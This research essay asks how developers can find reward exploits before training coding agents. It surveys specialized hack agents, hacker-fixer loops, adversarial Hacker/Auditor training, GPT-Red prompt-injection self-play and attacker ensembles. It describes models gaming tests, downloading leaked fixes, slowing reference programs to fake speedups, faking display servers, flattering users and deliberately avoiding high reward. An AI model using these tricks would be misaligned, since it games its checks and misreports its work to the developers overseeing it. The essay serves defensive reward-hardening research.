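The first replies used tasks on which the base model kept failing. *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) reports that a base model that reads images never solved mazes needing at least five steps or two turns in up to 512 tries, while its trained version solved about 10% of the two-turn mazes. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) contains examples of the base model both catching up and failing. On puzzles about colouring a graph with 15 points, the base model went from solving 10% with one try to 100% with 512. With 20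 points, it solved none with one or two tries, while the trained model solved 88% with one and 98% with two.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that pass@k can hide what a model has learned. Suppose training draws eight rollouts per problem and one succeeds. If the true success rate is about one in eight, the model is already practically certain to solve the problem within 256 tries. More training on that problem can't improve its pass@256, but can make the model's answers less varied and reduce its success on other problems. In their experiments, ordinary training made some problems solvable that the base model had failed 256 times, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of other problems. Training only on problems with no success in eight tries raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult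 benchmarks.

A model that fails 256 times may still be able to solve the problem. If it succeeds once in a thousand tries on average, it has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row. Yue and colleagues concede in turn that with an astronomically large number of tries, even random text would contain the right solution. Part of the disagreement is about how many tries should count as realistic.

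Yue and colleagues left open whether training does more when a model can act, see the result and act again. Zhai, Shao and colleagues tested this in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) with a model that could search for documents. Of 100 questions where the second search depended on the result of the first, the trained model solved 81 within 64 tries and the base model solved 77. The trained model solved five questions that the base model missed and missed one that the base model solved, a difference that could easily be chance. Zhu and colleagues provide stronger evidence, because their trained agents stayed ahead of the base models as the number of tries grew, on tasks that included coding. The advantage shrank or disappeared when the agents had only a few turns.

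The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a middle view, in which training mostly sharpens what a model can already do but may unlock new behaviour near the edge of its ability. Outside help can extend what the model can do. Yue and colleagues found that a model could solve more problems after learning from a stronger model's solutions, and *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports gains in pass@256 when a teacher guided the model on problems at or beyond its limit.

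None of these researchers looked for exploits, but their dispute affects whether a tester can find them in advance. If Yue and colleagues are right, the starting model can already produce the exploits that training will bring out, given enough tries. A thousand tries on every prompt in a batch the size of *MiMo-V2.6*'s would take about as much compute as 63 training steps, which might be feasible for a developer. The starting model could even be a better tester than the trained policy, because it produces a wider variety of answers. If the replies are right, the model will become able to produce some exploits only during training, so the developer will have to repeat the search with newer copies.

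Frontier coding agents work over many turns, so they are more like Zhu and colleagues' agents than like models that write out one maths solution. They are also trained for much longer than the models in any of these experiments. Samples from the starting policy probably cover a good deal of what the trained policy will do, but it would be unwise to assume that they cover all of it.

### Tries that build on one another

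Best-of-n and pass@k both assume independent tries, where nothing learned from one failure helps the next attempt. A tester can also search sequentially, looking at the result of each attempt before choosing the next. This can take far fewer tries when an exploit has several steps. Suppose an exploit has three steps and the model has a 1% chance of finding each. An independent try then has a one-in-a-million chance of finding the whole exploit. If the tester can see when a step has worked and continue from there, it needs about 100 tries per step, or 300 altogether.

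The saving depends on feedback about partial progress. If the only signal is a final score that stays at zero until all three steps are in place, the tester's odds are again one in a million. Testers of rewards often have more feedback than this, because a coding environment returns error messages and the developer can show the tester the grader's code. The developer can also save the state of the environment after a promising step and start many attempts from there, much as a Hex program explores several continuations from the same position. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reports an analogous result from a test of its training monitors, in which repeated attempts with feedback succeeded where single attempts did not.

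A policy that works over many turns also gets feedback within each rollout, and training seems to make it better at using that feedback. Zhu and colleagues compared individual actions by trained and base models in identical situations. In the coding task, the trained model chose the better action in 46.8% of situations, slightly less often than the base model. But when the researchers inserted a mistake into the previous step, the trained model chose the better action 67.3% of the time. It then completed the task in 38.5% of these situations, compared with 22.9% for the base model.

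This could also matter for exploits, since the models Gui tested mostly looked for leaked answers after an honest attempt had stalled. If the policy learns to recover from failed steps, it may also get better at completing an exploit after the first attempt fails. A tester copied from the policy before training would lack that skill, and compensating with more independent samples would take a lot of compute. A sequential search can supply some of the missing persistence by repeatedly returning to promising states.

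### Where search runs out

Both kinds of search still depend on what the model produces. Finding an exploit that occurs once in a billion tries takes about three billion independent tries, and a sequential search fails if the model never takes the first step. A rollout can also be extremely unlikely even if every step in it is ordinary. Zhu and colleagues found that the trained policy's individual actions were almost as plausible under the base model as the base model's own, even though the base model was very unlikely to produce the same long sequence.

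*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a small share of a model's token choices can account for most of its improvement from training. (A token is a word or part of a word.) Training had raised a small model's success rate on 120 competition maths problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers had the base model answer the problems again, but used the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. These substitutions made up only about 4% of the tokens, but they raised the success rate to 18.4%, about nine-tenths of the gain from training.

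The base model could therefore write nearly all of a good solution, but it rarely produced the few decisive tokens on its own. Zhang and colleagues also tried a form of search that favours answers the base model already considers likely, but it did not consistently improve results on these problems. That search had no information about whether an answer was correct, so a tester with access to the reward has a better chance. But the tester can't copy the decisive tokens from the trained policy, which doesn't exist yet. Just forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", as the trained model usually does, recovered 35% of the gain, so a good hint can sometimes help where more samples do not.

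The policy's own training is also a search, usually a very large one. At the scale of *MiMo-V2.6*, a thousand steps produce 25 million rollouts. Best-of-n draws every sample from the same fixed model, but training updates the policy after each step. A rewarded exploit therefore becomes more likely to recur, as Deng and colleagues observed, and the policy can build on it.

A developer could match this search by paying for a second training run as a rehearsal and inspecting what the policy learns. Even after a full rehearsal, the policy may learn an exploit in the real run that it did not learn in the rehearsal, because training is partly random.

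## Can a model trained or told to attack outdo an equally capable policy?

Two models of equal general ability can differ greatly in how well they find exploits. A developer can tell or train a copy of the policy to do nothing but look for exploits. This copy might keep finding exploits before the policy does, even if it is no more capable overall, just as a professional security tester can find vulnerabilities in software written by better programmers.

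A specialized attacker can stress-test the reward for an equally capable policy only if specialization makes it more likely to produce the exploits the policy will later find, not just familiar ones.

### Xiaomi's hack agent

Xiaomi used a specialized attacker to prepare the training run behind *MiMo-V2.6*, which it released in October 2026. Its engineers first cleaned the coding environments. Building a project with the official fix applied can leave logs, compiled files and cached copies that reveal the fix, so the engineers deleted these and cut off the version history where the task begins. They also isolated the environments from the network, because the model had searched for published fixes in earlier experiments. For example, when asked to repair a bug in the testing tool pytest, it had installed a newer release and read the source code.

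A dedicated hack agent then attacked the cleaned environments. The engineers gave it examples of exploits from the early experiments, and it tried those while searching for others. It found many exploits that had never appeared in training and that the clean-up had missed. The engineers closed them and ran the agent again, which exposed more weaknesses, and they repeated this until the agent could not find a working exploit in any environment. In the final training run, confirmed hacking stayed below 2% of rollouts for both the larger and the smaller model.

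The agent found exploits that the policy hadn't, which is encouraging for specialized attackers. But the comparison wasn't controlled. Xiaomi does not say which model the agent ran on or how many attempts it made in each environment, so its success could have come from greater ability or a longer search rather than specialization.

The 2% figure also has several possible causes. Before reinforcement learning, Xiaomi trained the model on corrected versions of the model's earlier hacks, in which it recognizes the faulty reasoning and returns to the task. During reinforcement learning, a grading model compared rollouts and set the reward to zero for any rollout it confirmed had relied on a leaked or outside answer. Xiaomi also kept auditing rollouts and used what it found to repair the environments further. It reports no comparison run without the hack agent, so the agent's contribution is unknown.

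Even 2% of a full training step would be about 500 rollouts, and the figure covers only recognized hacks. Those hacks earned no reward, so training would not have reinforced them. An exploit that the grading model graded as legitimate would have kept its reward and would not be counted in the figure.

### What it means to find nothing

Xiaomi's cycle ended with the first round in which the agent failed in every environment. Suppose, for illustration, that it made 100 attempts in each of 1,568 environments, the number of prompts in one training batch. Even after 156,800 failures, its true success rate could be as high as one in 52,000. A policy with the same rate would produce an exploit about once every two training steps. If the agent were 300 times as likely as the policy to produce an exploit, the policy would produce one about every 600 steps. So a round with no exploits is much more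 reassuring if the agent is much more likely than the policy to find them, but the round doesn't show whether it is.

*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether scoring code that withstands one model's attacks also withstands attacks from stronger models. In each loop, a hacker tries to earn full reward without doing the task, a fixer changes the scoring code to block whatever worked, and a solver checks that honest solutions still pass. If the hacker fails three times in a row, the loop stops and the task counts as "robust against the current hacker". Google's Gemini 3 Flash played both the hacker and the fixer. The researchers then told two stronger models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, to attack the repaired scoring code without seeing it.

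They tried this on KernelBench, where a model earns reward by writing fast programs for graphics chips. The reward ended up much safer when the hacker kept finding exploits than when it ran out. In the most basic version, the hacker couldn't read the scoring code and fixers didn't share repairs across tasks. The hacker ran out of exploits after two rounds, which ended the loop. Opus then succeeded in 61% of its attacks, the same as before the repairs, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 76% to 20%. In the full version, the hacker could read the code and fixers shared repairs across 100 tasks. That hacker was still finding new exploits after 14 rounds, but both stronger models' success rates had fallen to zero by the eighth.

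One of its discoveries shows how access to the scoring code helps. KernelBench calculates speedup by dividing a reference program's running time by the submitted program's. The hacker slowed the reference program down and earned a reported speedup of 93,862 times. Hackers that could read the code used this trick twice, while those that couldn't never used it in 49 attempts. So instructions, information and repeated repairs let a weaker model protect a reward against stronger ones.

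The KernelBench fixers also blocked a standard way of submitting honest programs, and the researchers later had to relax those repairs. All KernelBench tasks share the same scoring code, so one good repair protects every task. Results were weaker on 77 varied command-line tasks from Terminal Bench. Gemini 3.1 Pro's attack success rate there fell from 39% to 17%, but the share of honest attempts that passed also fell, from 76% to 65%.

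*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) uses a similar stopping rule, which lets the loop end early if the hacker uses up its budget of attacks without success. Instructed attackers do find many flaws. Zhong and colleagues found 323 hackable tasks among 1,968, and *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) cites another automated audit that found 219 flaws in ten benchmarks. But these counts leave out any flaws the attackers missed.

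Zhong and colleagues argue that such misses matter less when the hacker and the policy belong to the same generation of models. The two learned from similar data, so they should come up with similar exploits, and the hacker is unlikely to miss what the policy would find. This is plausible at the start of training but becomes less convincing as the policy learns from millions of rewarded attempts that the hacker never made.

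*Avalon-M1* (2026), which describes the training of teams of agents in 147 environments, gives an idea of how many flaws can remain after screening. The developers audited the environments before training, but reported that "the real test came during training". During the run they made 305 fixes in 114 environment repositories, including some for tasks that were simply broken. Agents asked to write a database server in Rust had submitted a program that just launched a server written in Python. The sandbox meant to prevent this had never switched on, and the grader ran without it and gave no warning.

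After the developers removed leaked fixes from the version history of one set of tasks, agents in 24 of 66 sessions downloaded the project or its fix from the internet instead. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the rest. The developers also checked Xiaomi's public coding tasks and found that 519 of 2,698 still contained the solution on another branch of the version history. It is unknown whether Xiaomi's hack agent had screened those tasks. If it had, it missed a very simple leak in about a fifth of them.

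Screening before training therefore works best together with repairs during it. *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (2026) proposes automating these repairs. When a policy exploits an environment, the method replaces it with a patched version if the exploit no longer works, an honest solution still passes and the patch respects the task's specification. The method doesn't punish the rollout that revealed the problem. On hard tasks, where honest successes are scarce, discarding hacked rollouts could leave the policy with nothing to learn from.

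### Training an attacker against a reward model

A prompt can change what a model tries to do, but training can also make the model better at it. The clearest examples involve reward models. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains an attacking model called the Hacker together with a classifier called the Auditor. The Hacker starts from the same model as the policy it is meant to anticipate, so the two start out equally capable.

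The Hacker writes answers that a fixed reward model will score highly. The Auditor looks at the reward model's internal activations and estimates the probability A that an answer is genuine. The Hacker's training maximizes

R + λ log A − β KL,

where R is the score from the reward model. The middle term is a penalty for being caught: it is close to zero if the Auditor believes that the answer is genuine, and strongly negative if it doesn't. The last term uses KL divergence to keep the Hacker's writing close to that of the starting model. λ and β set the strength of the two penalties.

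The Auditor trains on answers that people preferred, labeled as genuine, and on some of the Hacker's answers, labeled as exploits. These score higher than the preferred answer but differ from the rejected answer in an unusual way, judged by the reward model's activations. The Auditor updates mainly when the Hacker is fooling it, and it keeps training on old exploits so that it doesn't forget them.

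In the second stage, the researchers freeze the Auditor and train the real policy on the reward R × A^γ, where A is the Auditor's estimate of the probability that an answer is genuine. With γ = 2, an answer rated 89% likely to be genuine keeps 79% of its reward, while one rated 21% keeps about 4%. The 89% and 21% are the Auditor's average ratings for genuine answers and exploits, respectively, in a test where the reward model gave the two groups almost the same score (0.91 and 0.89).

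The researchers tried the method on three kinds of exploit: agreeing with users who are wrong (sycophancy), padding answers, and gaming visible tests in coding tasks. The table gives the results for an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1.

| Measure | Before reinforcement learning | Ordinary training | Reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | Reward adjusted by the Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
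| Sycophantic answers | 34.1% | 67.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Average answer length, in tokens | 142 | 341 | 184 | 157 |
| Coding answers that game the tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 32.3% | 18.4% |

The policy remained useful. With the Auditor, its helpfulness score was 78.6, compared with 79.2 after ordinary training, and it solved slightly more coding problems on hidden tests. The Hacker's answers alone also prevented much of the damage (fourth column).

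But the Hacker did not exploit the reward more than an ordinary policy does. When the researchers trained a Hacker on all three tasks, its answers were sycophantic 68.9% of the time and gamed the coding tests 59.7% of the time, compared with 72.4% and 61.3% for a policy after ordinary training. The penalty for being caught probably held the Hacker back, so these numbers don't measure its skill alone. Its main advantage was that it found the exploits before the real run, so the Auditor could learn from them.

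Beigi and colleagues take a risk by freezing the Auditor, a classifier trained against a Hacker that tries to evade it. They reason that it will withstand an ordinary policy, which has no such aim. It did in their experiments, which used models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. They acknowledge that their method can miss failures that look like preferred answers inside the reward model, or that come from flaws in the human preferences.

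### Exploits that an ordinary policy might never produce

The KL penalty in the Hacker's training limits it to fairly natural writing, which an ordinary policy is also likely to produce. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) removed this limit to see how far wrong a reward model could go. Its attacker writes an answer, and a fixed substitution table then turns the answer into nonsense by swapping almost every token for a different one. The reward model scores only the nonsense. Through reinforcement learning, the attacker learns which of its sentences become high-scoring nonsense.

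The main target was a reward model that ranked first on RewardBench 2, a public test of such models. In one version, the substitution table was a random shuffle of the vocabulary, and the attacker and the reward model were both based on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Before training, only 1.1% of the scrambled answers scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt, but after training all 800 did, averaging 43.8 points to GPT-5's 17.5. Sequences of random tokens averaged −3.4 and never beat GPT-5, so the reward model did not score nonsense highly in general, and the attacker had to find a kind that it did.

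Another version of the attack succeeded in 97.6% of cases and exposed a flaw that a test with shorter answers would have missed. The nonsense averaged more than 30 points at its full length of 2,048 tokens, but about 7 points, well below GPT-5's answers, when cut to 1,792 tokens.

A model of modest size can therefore become very good at finding exploits if it trains for nothing else. It is doubtful that a real policy would find the same ones. A policy starts out writing ordinary language, and its training often includes a KL penalty that discourages it from drifting far from that. Zhang and colleagues switched that penalty off, and the substitution table let their attacker reach nonsense that a policy would have to write out token by token. In terms of Lyu and colleagues' exposure measure, the reward model accepts these exploits nearly every time, but a policy's chance of producing them is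 close to zero.

A developer can block exploits that use unreadable answers with a simple readability check, but this may not make the real run any safer. A strong KL penalty keeps the attacker close to exploits that the policy could plausibly learn, but leaves it little room to get ahead of the policy. A weak penalty lets it find flaws that matter only if the policy's behaviour also changes a great deal. The number of exploits an attacker finds is therefore a poor measure of its usefulness unless someone also estimates how likely the policy is to produce each one.

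### GPT-Red as an analogy

The largest known attempt to train a specialized attacker targeted models, so it is only an analogy for testing rewards. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to find prompt injections. These are instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page or an email, to make the agent act against its user's wishes.

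GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, and learned by self-play, in which an attacker and its opponents train at the same time. In each game, the training system picks a task and a defending model. The attacker can change one limited piece of text that the defender will read. Before submitting a final version, it can test drafts on the defender and revise them based on the results. The attacker earns reward if the attack works, and the defender earns reward for resisting it and completing the original task. OpenAI trained GPT-Red with about as much compute as it had used for the reinforcement learning of its recent GPT-5 models.

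OpenAI also came close to testing this question by comparing GPT-Red with a copy of GPT-5.5 that had no attack training. Both used the same software to attack a coding agent on ten data-theft tasks that GPT-Red had not trained on, with three runs each. They did about equally well on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red kept making progress. Since both began as the same model, the difference came from the attack training.

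GPT-Red also found working attacks on every earlier GPT-5 model, including GPT-5.5. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In a test without outside protections, GPT-Red succeeded against the new model less than 4% of the time. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over half and 89% of attacks on a harder set of attack types and scenarios that OpenAI had kept out of its training.

A rate below 4% is about as hard to interpret as Xiaomi's clean round, because GPT-5.6 may be robust in general or may have learned to resist only the kinds of attack that GPT-Red tends to use. OpenAI cautions that humans may find new classes of attack that GPT-Red does not try.

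When OpenAI's attacker trained against a single defender, it often settled on a narrow class of attacks. OpenAI stabilized the training by using many defenders with different weaknesses, so the attacker had to adapt to each one. In an experiment with nine defenders, attacks that worked on one often failed on the others. An attacker trained to exploit rewards could also settle on a narrow class of attacks if it trained on a single coding environment. If deleting the test file always earned full reward, the training would not encourage it to find other exploits. A developer could avoid this by training the attacker on many environments and repairing each exploit as it appears.

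A trained attacker can also hack its own reward. OpenAI's attackers often exploited ambiguous cases in which the grader recorded a violation although the defender had arguably done nothing wrong. OpenAI also had to reject attacks that altered parts of the task that an attacker would not control. The problem would be worse in tests of rewards, because an undeserved high score is usually harder to recognize than a successful prompt injection.

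Cost is another obstacle. Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for its larger model, and training an attacker at the same scale would roughly double that. But an attacker, unlike a rehearsal, can be reused. GPT-Red worked against models and software it hadn't trained with, so a developer might spread the cost over several training runs.

### Known and new kinds of exploit

These results are good evidence that specialization gives an attacker an advantage in finding familiar kinds of exploit. The examples, training tasks and scoring code all direct it towards weaknesses that people can already describe. It may find new instances of them, as Xiaomi's agent did. But all five typical hacks that Xiaomi describes are ways of obtaining a published fix, and finding such a fix in a new place is a much smaller discovery than finding a new way to fool a grader.

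The evidence that attack training transfers to unfamiliar kinds of exploit is mixed. In Beigi and colleagues' experiments, training a Hacker only to game coding tests also raised its rate of sycophancy from 36.2% to 58.7%. Training on sycophancy raised the rate of test gaming from 4.2% to 28.3%. But the starting model already did both occasionally, so training may have made the Hacker more willing to use any exploit it knew, without making it better at discovering others.

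Recognition transferred less well. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, an Auditor trained on sycophancy and tested on padding, or the reverse, scored 0.75 to 0.77. When either the training or the test involved code, scores were only 0.55 to 0.62. An Auditor trained on sycophancy reduced test gaming from 61.3% to 48.2%, while one trained on coding reduced it to 19.6%.

The Terminal Bench results show a similar gap. The hacker-fixer loop more than halved the success rate of a stronger model's attacks, but the success rate of attacks based on published, human-devised exploits fell only from 50% to 39%. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to creative leaps that current agents miss. They add that the result is less worrying because exploits found by other models more closely match what a policy would learn in training. That argument depends on policies continuing to resemble the agents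 that stand in for them as attackers.

A copy of the policy is the attacker most like it, but a model testing its own reward might hold back. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) showed in *Exploration Hacking* that this is possible by training models that deliberately avoided high-reward actions and kept doing so through further reinforcement learning.

A fairly simple experiment could directly test whether a specialized attacker finds new kinds of exploits before an equally capable policy does. A developer could give the attacker a fixed budget, record every exploit it finds, and then train a policy of equal starting ability on the same environments without repairing them. The share of the policy's exploits that the attacker had already found would measure the attacker's lead. Separating out the kinds of exploit that appeared in the attacker's examples or training would show whether that lead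 extends to new kinds. Zhong and colleagues came closest to this, but their stronger models were instructed to attack and were not learning from the reward. The developer would have to deliberately let a policy learn to hack, so it would be safer to run the experiment on a small model first.

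## Do several attackers together find what one misses?

A developer can use several attackers instead of improving one. Models from different companies are trained differently, so one may try an exploit that another doesn't. The group succeeds if any member finds an exploit, so an extra member can only add to what the group finds.

Suppose five attackers each miss 30% of the exploits in a set of environments. If their misses are independent, the chance that all five miss a given exploit is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. Together they would find about 99.76% of the exploits, more than a single attacker that finds 99%.

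Independence means that one attacker's failure doesn't change the chance that the next will fail. This is unlikely to hold, because an exploit that one model misses is probably harder than average. The beta-binomial model allows for this by giving each exploit its own difficulty, while keeping the average miss rate at 30%. The correlation ranges from 0, where all exploits are equally hard to find, to 1, where each exploit is either found by every attacker or missed by every attacker.

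At a correlation of 0.5, the calculation is simple. Treat the average rate as the record of one earlier attempt, made up of 0.3 of a miss and 0.7 of a find, then add each new result to the record. The first attacker misses with probability 0.3/1. If it does, the record holds 1.3 misses in 2 attempts, so the second attacker misses with probability 1.3/2, or 65%. The chance that all five miss is

(0.3/1) × (1.3/2) × (2.3/3) × (3.3/4) × (4.3/5) = 10.6%.

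That is more than 40 times the figure for independent attackers. (For another correlation ρ, the starting record counts as (1 − ρ)/ρ attempts instead of one.)

Some exploits may also be beyond every attacker in the group. The last column of the table assumes that 10% of exploits are, and that the attackers miss the rest independently, at a rate that keeps each attacker's overall miss rate at 30%.

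| Attackers | All miss, if independent | All miss, if correlation is 0.5 | All miss, if 10% of exploits are beyond everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 19.5% | 14.4% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 10.6% | 10.0% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 6.6% | 10.0% |
| 100 | practically 0 | 1.3% | 10.0% |

If exploits differ only in how hard they are to find, larger groups of attackers keep finding more of them, though slowly. But the miss rate stops falling at 10%, however many attackers join, if there are some exploits that none of them can conceive of. With five attackers the two cases look almost the same, so a developer with a small group can't easily tell whether adding more would help.

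### How much do models' errors coincide?

Most of the evidence on shared errors comes from exam questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, introduced a measure called CAPA, which corrects for the fact that two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

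Observed agreement is the chance that two models pick the same answer, based on the probabilities they assign to the options. Expected agreement is that chance for two unrelated models of the same accuracy. For example, two unrelated models that each get 80% of four-option questions right would agree about 65.3% of the time. If two models with that accuracy agree 80% of the time, their CAPA is 0.42.

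Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty didn't seem to explain much of this trend, which was stronger in models trained to follow instructions.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler measure, which is how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The average was 42% among 349 models on one leaderboard, compared with 13% for random guessing, and 60% among 71 models on another, compared with 33%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture gave the same wrong answer more often, but accurate models also did so even when they had neither in common.

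Both results suggest that overlap grows with capability, which would make a group of frontier attackers less useful. But some of the overlap may come from faulty answer keys. As models make fewer real mistakes, a larger share of their recorded errors may be correct answers that the key marks wrong, and accurate models would agree on those. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026), a test of common sense, found some evidence of the opposite trend. The failures of weaker models overlapped most, and Claude Opus 4.7 was the least like the others. That comparison didn't adjust for accuracy, though, and models that fail more often will overlap more by chance.

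For a group of attackers, the relevant measure is how often every member fails on the same problem. CAPA and Kim and colleagues' measure don't quite fit, because an attacker that misses an exploit doesn't produce a wrong answer that could match another attacker's. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers and found that all of them failed on 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2%. All 18 models tested on 63 hard programming problems failed on the same five, or 7.9%. Some of these failures may be due to automatic grading, since a faulty grader can make every model look wrong at once.

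Chen also shows that correlations between pairs of models can't determine how often a whole group fails. In the last column of the table, the correlation between any two attackers is only 0.26. From that, the beta-binomial model predicts that 4.0% of exploits will be missed by all five attackers, but the actual figure is 10.0%. On the maths problems, a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted that all 67 models would fail on about 2% of problems, less than half the actual rate. The predictions were accurate for pairs but got worse as the group grew.

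The format of the questions also made a large difference. When models answered graduate-level science questions by multiple choice, at least one model got each question right. When Chen removed the options and the models wrote their own answers, they all failed on the same 10 of 79 questions. With enough models, one will guess the right option by luck. Searching for an exploit is much more like answering without options, so multiple-choice results probably make groups of attackers look better than they are.

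### A group of attackers doesn't vote

Much of the pessimism about groups of models concerns voting. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Each model was wrong about a third of the time. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of items, compared with about 0.004% if their errors had been independent. Kohli calculated that the panel carried as much information as about two independent votes, and it did no better than its best member.

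The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39. For nine judges with that correlation, the beta-binomial model predicts that all nine will be wrong on 4.7% of items, close to the actual rate. So the model can be a fair approximation for a small group, even though its assumptions may fail for a large one.

Attackers don't need a majority, because an attacker can demonstrate an exploit by running it. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how much this can matter. At least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. A panel of voters throws away what only one member knows, while a group of attackers can use it. (These were multiple-choice questions too, so lucky guesses account for part of the 98.4%.)

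Mixing models also looks better than running more copies of the best one, provided that the other models are about as good. In one of Chen's comparisons, repeated answers from the same model had an error correlation of 0.80, while answers from different models of similar accuracy had a correlation of 0.42. If missed exploits were correlated to the same degree, five copies of an attacker that misses 30% of exploits would together miss 21.6%, and five different attackers with the same miss rate would together miss 8.1%.

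Choosing models from different companies may not add much diversity. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 judge configurations to check product labels, errors had a correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 between them. But *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found no clear difference between within-family and cross-family correlations when small models estimated unknown quantities. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), groups selected for diversity gave the same wrong answer only slightly less often than other groups of similar ability, and the difference could have been due to chance.

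### Groups that looked for real exploits

In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) told three frontier models to hack 1,860 command-line tasks. After more than 40,000 attempts, they confirmed that 331 of the tasks were hackable. They noticed that the models had different styles of exploit, which suggests that a group may find more than one model alone. But they don't report how many exploits only one model found, which would show how much each model added.

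The models also differed in how readily they followed the instruction to cheat. Claude Opus 4.6 solved the confirmed tasks honestly in 42% of its attempts, compared with 9% for GPT-5.4 and 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some members of a group may therefore not work as attackers.

A single task can have several exploits, so a group of attackers that finds a way to hack every vulnerable task may still have missed most of the exploits. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* describes a task from the same audit that required the agent to set up a virtual display with three screen resolutions. Agents passed the tests by installing empty packages with the right names, by starting a dummy process that looked like the display server, and by replacing the program that reports resolutions with a script that printed the expected text.

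A reward flaw that every attacker misses is dangerous only if the policy can find it. It therefore helps to have attackers that resemble the policy, but using many similar attackers mostly duplicates effort. A group built around copies of the policy, with some quite different models added, would cover what the policy is likely to try first and some of what it might learn later. The extra models are worth adding only if they help more than using the same compute to run a single attacker for longer.

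### Ensembles of graders

Researchers tried combining graders before they tried combining attackers. An ensemble of reward models combines several graders' scores for each answer, so an answer that fools one grader may still get a low score overall. Coste and colleagues (2023) argued that such ensembles effectively mitigate reward hacking. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) were more cautious in *Helping or Herding?*.

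Eisenstein and colleagues trained five language models from scratch that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the sample of training text. They then made five reward models from each, again with different seeds. All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But on two of the tasks, pairs of reward models made from different language models disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best.

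Ensembles of five graders were more robust than single graders, and they worked best when each grader came from a different original model. Some exploits still worked because all the graders made the same mistake. Models trained to write factually consistent summaries made them too short, models trained for summary quality made them too long, and assistants overused formulaic answers. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains this mathematically. Averaging removes the graders' independent errors, but the policy still learns any bias they share.

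Ensembles of graders and groups of attackers fail in different ways. When the final score is an average, an exploit can succeed even if one grader sees through it. A single attacker that finds the exploit is enough to get it fixed. The closest equivalent among graders is to use the lowest score, which lets any one of them veto an answer, but Eisenstein and colleagues found that this generally worked less well than averaging or similar methods. (OpenAI's use of many defenders to train GPT-Red is different again, because it varied the targets.)

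### Counting the exploits that nobody found

A developer can estimate how many exploits a group missed from how much its members' discoveries overlap. Suppose one attacker finds 40 exploits and another finds 30, of which 20 are the same. The second attacker found 20 of the first one's 40, so it seems to find about half of all exploits. If its 30 discoveries are half of the total, there are about 60 exploits:

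40 × 30 / 20 = 60.

Together the attackers found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50, so about 10 of the estimated 60 remain unseen. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many turn up in a second catch. With numbers this small, chance alone gives the estimated total a standard error of about 5, so the number unseen could plausibly range from almost none to about 20.

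The larger problem is that the method assumes the attackers search independently. Suppose there were 100 exploits. Independent attackers with these totals would share about 12, and the formula would correctly give 100. If they tend to find the same exploits, they might share 20, and the formula would give 60. The developer would then expect 10 unseen exploits when there are 50. The estimate also leaves out exploits that neither attacker can find, because these don't affect the overlap. It is best treated as a minimum, unless the attackers specialize in different kinds of exploit, which can reduce their overlap and make the estimate too high.

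The developer also has to decide when two exploits are the same. The three tricks in the virtual display task could count as three exploits or as one exploit, "faking the display". Broad categories make the attackers' discoveries overlap more, which reduces the estimated share of exploits that nobody found.

Software security offers an analogy. *SoK* (2026), a survey of language models in vulnerability research, cites an estimate that other people rediscover only about 5.7% of privately held software flaws each year. When separate searches overlap this little, many flaws probably remain undiscovered. The survey adds that researchers still disagree about whether finding flaws eventually uses them up.

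### Planting exploits to test the tester

The other method is to plant exploits whose locations the developer knows and see how many the tester finds. If a tester finds 45 of 50 planted exploits, its recall (the share of existing exploits that it finds) is 90%. If it also finds 18 natural exploits, there are probably about 20 in total, so about two remain unfound. The calculation is the same as in overlap counting, with the person who planted the exploits as the second attacker. The method works only if the planted exploits are as hard to find as the natural ones.

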